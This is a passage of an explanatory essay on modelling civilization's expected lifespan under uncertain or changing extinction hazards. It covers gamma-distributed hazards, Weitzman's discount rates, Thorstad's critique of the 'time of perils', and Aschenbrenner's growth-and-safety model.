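The effective hazard at any date is the average of the two hazards, weighted by how probable each is at that date. It falls over time because continued survival makes the lower hazard more probable, even though the world gets no safer. If the hazard were known and constant, surviving 500 years would leave the expected remaining lifespan unchanged, but here it nearly doubles, from about 50,000 years to about 99,000.

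The same method applies to Stern's rate of 0.1 percent a year. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online essay, mentions the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this rate is at least ten times too high. If 0.1 and 0.01 percent are equally credible, civilization's mean lifespan is 5,500 years instead of 1,000. The chance of lasting another 10,000 years rises from 1 in 22,000 to 18 percent, but the chance of surviving a century rises only from 90.5 to 94.7 percent.

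### A continuous range of hazards

Few people would choose between exactly two hazards. A more flexible way to describe uncertainty is the gamma distribution, a family of curves for positive quantities with a shape k and a scale b. The average hazard is kb, and for a given average, a smaller k puts more of the probability close to zero. Averaging e^(−ht) over this distribution gives

S(t) = (1 + bt)^(−k)

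The effective hazard in year t is kb/(1 + bt). It starts at the average hazard, kb, and falls towards zero. The mean lifespan is still the area under S(t). It equals 1/(b(k − 1)) if k is above 1, and is infinite if k is 1 or less. The average hazard is Stern's 0.1 percent throughout the table.

| Belief about the hazard | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 10,000 years | Median lifespan | Mean lifespan |
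|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 90.5 percent | 0.005 percent | 693 years | 1,000 years |
| k = 2 | 90.7 percent | 2.8 percent | 828 years | 2,000 years |
| k = 1 | 90.9 percent | 9.1 percent | 1,000 years | infinite |
| k = 0.5 | 91.3 percent | 21.8 percent | 1,500 years | infinite |

All four beliefs give almost the same chance of surviving a century, so a forecast for 2100 can't help anyone choose between them.

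Extinction is certain in every row, even where the mean is infinite. The mean is infinite when k is 1 or below because the chance of survival falls too slowly. With k = 1, there is a 0.9 percent chance that the hazard is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year. This adds about 2,300 years to the mean because the lifespans involved are so long. The next range, from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million, is a tenth as likely but has lifespans ten times as long, so it adds another 2,300 years, as does each tenfold range after it. Gott's rule is also a case of k = 1, with b equal to one divided by humanity's age.

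The mean for k = 1 is infinite only if nothing else limits how long humanity can last. If some other limit stopped humanity from lasting beyond a million years, the mean would be about 6,900 years, and with a limit of a billion years it would be about 13,800. The median is 1,000 years in both cases.

### Uncertain discount rates

Martin Weitzman found the same pattern in discount rates. Dasgupta describes how Weitzman asked economists for their single best rate for long-term environmental projects, and 2,160 of them replied. Weitzman set aside 46 answers of zero and three below zero, and the rest resembled a gamma distribution. If each rate ρ has a probability π of being right, the single rate that gives the same average weight to a benefit in year t is

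a(t) = −ln(Σ π e^(−ρt)) / t

If the rates are hazards, the sum is the survival probability S(t), and a(t) is the implied annual hazard. This hazard starts at the average of the possible rates and falls towards the lowest. In the official's example, it is 0.5 percent at the start, 0.14 percent over 500 years and 0.008 percent over 10,000 years.

Some economists dispute this way of averaging when the uncertainty is about interest rates. It is safer for hazards, because the average of the possible survival chances is the chance of survival. But anyone who applies it to hazards can't set aside the zeros as Weitzman did, because even a 2 percent chance that the hazard is zero forever makes the mean lifespan infinite.

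Toby Ord covers discounting in an appendix to *The Precipice*. According to *The discount rate is not zero*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, he would discount future lives only for the "catastrophe rate", the chance that a catastrophe prevents them. The essay argues that any discount rate above zero makes humanity's expected future finite, even if it is vast. This holds for a known, constant rate, but not for an uncertain one if k is 1 or less.

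Dasgupta did not answer Weitzman's survey, because he saw no reason for a discount rate to stay the same for 300 years or more. His objection also applies to the official with two possible hazards, who assumes that whichever one is correct will never change.

### A danger that passes

Suppose humanity faces a 10 percent risk of extinction spread evenly over the next 30 years, and after that only a natural hazard of 1 in 870,000 a year, the fossil limit based on the genus *Homo*. The risk in the first period is equivalent to a hazard of 0.35 percent a year. If S is the chance of surviving that period, and h₁ and h₂ are the hazards during and after it, then

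mean = (1 − S)/h₁ + S/h₂

The first term is about 28 years and the second is 0.9 × 870,000, or 783,000 years, so the mean is about 783,000 years. If the first hazard lasted forever, the mean would be 285 years. The two forecasts are identical for the next 30 years, but the first mean is more than 2,700 times the second.

The length of the dangerous period therefore matters a great deal. In the table, the hazard stays at 0.35 percent a year until the period ends.

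| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of surviving it | Mean lifespan | Median lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 90 percent | 783,000 years | 511,000 years |
| 100 years | 70 percent | 612,000 years | 298,000 years |
| 300 years | 35 percent | 304,000 years | 197 years |
| 1,000 years | 3 percent | 26,000 years | 197 years |
| 3,000 years | 0.003 percent | 308 years | 197 years |
| Forever | 0 | 285 years | 197 years |

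If the danger lasts 300 years, civilization has an expected lifespan of 304,000 years but will more likely than not end within two centuries. Nearly all of that average comes from the minority of cases in which civilization survives the danger.

The later hazard matters just as much. If the danger passes after 30 years but leaves a man-made hazard of 0.01 percent a year, a tenth of Stern's rate, civilization lasts about 9,000 years on average instead of 783,000.

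### Whether the present is a time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilizations become able to destroy themselves before they learn to control that power, and that those that survive what he called the time of perils become much safer. If he was right, calculating 1/h from today's risk greatly underestimates civilization's expected lifespan.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the evidence supports this. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he considers a pessimist who puts the risk of extinction at 20 percent a century. If the risk never changes, humanity can expect to last about 400 more years. If it drops to 0.1 percent a century after two centuries, the expected lifespan is about 64,000 years. But if the drop comes only after 20 centuries, the figure is about 1,550 years, because the chance of surviving that long is only about 1 percent.

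His main concern is the value of reducing the risk. In his model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life if the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1 percent. (He writes 160 centuries, but his table and formula give that figure only for a later risk of 0.01 percent.) If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century. High risk today therefore makes prevention enormously valuable only if the danger is brief and the later risk is very low.

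Pessimists usually blame the danger on new technology. Thorstad replies that future technology will be more powerful still, so by their own reasoning the risk could just as easily rise. He considers three reasons why it might fall instead:

- **Wisdom.** Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details of how this would happen or how much it would help. If a country with 5 percent of the world's people began to act for everyone, its reason to prevent extinction would grow at most twentyfold, which he thinks is far too little.
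- **Wealth.** Richer societies may spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but he doubts the economic model behind it.
- **Settling other planets.** This would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 a century, out of a total of 1 in 6. A colony on Mars might not escape a hostile AI or an engineered disease.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that the type of risk matters. Nuclear war is a state risk, which continues for as long as the weapons exist. The arrival of AI more capable than people may be a transition risk, which people face once and then leave behind if they survive. It may also be impossible to build such a system, in which case there is no such danger. That uncertainty doesn't start over each century, so it shouldn't be counted as a recurring hazard.

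Thorstad says in a footnote that he won't address the argument that AI could end the time of perils, because it raises too many questions for one paper. This leaves a large gap in his case, since pessimists such as Ord attribute most of the risk to AI. An AI that managed every other danger would produce the sharp drop in risk that Thorstad finds hard to explain, though people would first have to build it safely.

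The reply gives a 5 or 10 percent chance that something secures humanity's long-term survival. Asked why it shouldn't be 0.5 or 50 percent, its author called the figure a subjective judgement but was confident that 0.5 percent was too low. The mean survival time depends heavily on this choice. For example, after 30 years with a total risk of 10 percent, the hazard could either fall to the natural rate or continue at the same yearly rate forever.

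| Probability that the danger passes after 30 years | Mean lifespan | Median lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 4,200 years | 199 years |
| 5 percent | 39,000 years | 210 years |
| 50 percent | 392,000 years | 654 years |

Thorstad is right that pessimists need an argument for a fall in risk. But the mean returns to 285 years only for someone nearly certain that the danger never passes, and his arguments don't justify that certainty. The median is much closer to his view, because someone who gives the fall only a 5 percent chance should still put the median at about two centuries.

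### Growth and spending on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed in 2020 that growth could create a time of perils and later end it. In his model, the yearly hazard depends on how much people consume and how much they produce for safety:

h = c × C^ε × H^(−β)

C is consumption, H is the output of the safety sector, and c, ε and β are constants. Consumption raises the hazard and safety lowers it. For example, if ε and β are both 1 and technology stays the same, raising the share of workers in safety from 1 to 10 percent cuts the hazard by 91 percent.

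As people get richer, an extra pound of consumption matters less to them and a longer future becomes worth more, so they move workers into safety work. The hazard can therefore rise for a while before it falls. This resembles the environmental Kuznets curve, a theory that pollution first grows with income and then declines.

If the hazard falls quickly enough, extinction is not certain, even in the very long run. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−A), where A is the sum of all future hazards. If Stern's annual hazard of 0.1 percent fell by 1 percent of itself each year, A would be 0.1 and humanity would have a 90 percent chance of never dying out. If it fell by 0.1 percent of itself each year, that chance would be 37 percent. The mean lifespan is infinite in both cases. A slower decline may not be enough. For example, if the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, A is infinite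 and extinction is certain.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth can reduce the total risk in this model even if it raises the yearly risk, because people become rich enough to prioritize safety sooner. Suppose a society faces a hazard of 0.3 percent a year for 100 years, for a total risk of 26 percent. If it gets through the same stage in 50 years, the total risk is 14 percent. If faster growth also raises the hazard to 0.5 percent a year, the total is 22 percent. The total exceeds 26 percent only if the hazard more than doubles.

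Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) develop this reasoning in *Existential Risk and Growth*, and in a December 2024 revision they name extreme policy failures as one exception. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that total risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero, which may easily be high. If dangerous technology already exists, stopping growth offers no protection because the existing hazard continues. But Aschenbrenner warned in the original paper that catastrophe may eventually be unavoidable if a larger economy strongly raises the risk and safety research yields less and less.

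Several objections concern how the model represents danger:

- Thorstad argues that technology, more than consumption, drives the largest risks, and that safety research can itself be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct one towards it.
- *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a review of Aschenbrenner's original paper, calls the hazard equation a vast simplification and its conclusions "not very robust".
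- A comment in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are.

The model also assumes that society divides its resources in the best way. A comment on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggests that people will keep spending on survival until the last pound buys only a pound's worth of safety. That is reasonable for a single decision-maker, but a country pays the full cost of its efforts to prevent extinction and gets only part of the benefit, so Thorstad expects countries to spend too little.

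*The Economics of p(doom)* includes a model without the safety term, in which the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so steady exponential growth adds the same amount to the hazard every year. If the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today and rises by 0.1 percentage points each century, the mean lifespan is about 310 years, not the 1,000 years that 1/h gives for today's hazard. 1/h also overstates the lifespan of aging states.

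These models show which assumptions make the danger temporary, but they can't establish that it is, because nobody has measured ε or β for extinction.

### Hazards that policy can change

A government shouldn't include the extinction hazard in a fixed discount rate if safety spending can lower that hazard. Freeman and Groom accept this method for a small background risk that policy can't affect, but otherwise want the hazard modeled directly, including when it rises and falls with the economy. Citing Dasgupta, they warn that the method treats an uncertain future as certain and only gives its benefits less weight.

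Suppose a program to prevent pandemics takes 1 percent of everyone's well-being each year and cuts the annual extinction hazard from 0.1 to 0.09 percent. An official who keeps the hazard fixed in the discount rate counts the loss of well-being but not the lower hazard, so she rejects the program. If she models the hazard directly, the expected future rises from 1,000 years of present well-being to 1,100 (0.99 × 1,111), and the program is clearly worth having.

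The official must then judge how good existence is compared with extinction, which the shortcut let her ignore. If present life were barely better than extinction, the extra years would add little value, and a cost that seems small today could outweigh them.

An analyst also has to make an assumption about the risk after the danger passes. The discussion of *The discount rate is not zero* includes a case with 10 billion people, a 10 percent risk of extinction over ten years and practically none afterwards. The expected number of future years of human life is infinite, but a program that removed the ten-year risk could have almost no value if it only delayed extinction by a second, which would add just 317 years of life across the population. An analyst therefore can't work out how much the program would add from civilization's mean lifespan without it.

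### When a mean misleads

Two forecasts can have the same mean lifespan but give very different chances of surviving the next century. Under Stern's constant hazard, civilization lasts 1,000 years on average and has a 90.5 percent chance of surviving the century. Another forecaster might be 99 percent sure that the hazard is 10 percent a year and give the remaining 1 percent to a hazard of 1 in 99,000 a year. Her mean is also 1,000 years, but her median is seven years, and she gives civilization a 1 percent chance of surviving the century.

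The mean lifespan is the right number for a planner who values every future year equally and wants the expected total. It is a poor guide to whether anyone will be alive to use a flood barrier in 30 years. An official who wants to know that needs S(30), the chance of surviving 30 years, which is also the exact weight to put on a benefit in that year to account for extinction risk. If she has the whole survival curve, she doesn't need to summarize it as a lifespan.

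A median is easier to interpret than a mean, and an unlikely but very long future can't dominate it. But cases with different long-term prospects can have the same median. In the example of a danger that passes, the median is 197 years whether the danger lasts 300 years or forever. Reporting the chance of survival to several dates, including distant ones, shows the difference. In both cases, there is a 90 percent chance of surviving 30 years and a 35 percent chance of surviving 300. The chance of surviving a million years is 11 percent if the danger ends after 300 years, and practically zero if it never does.
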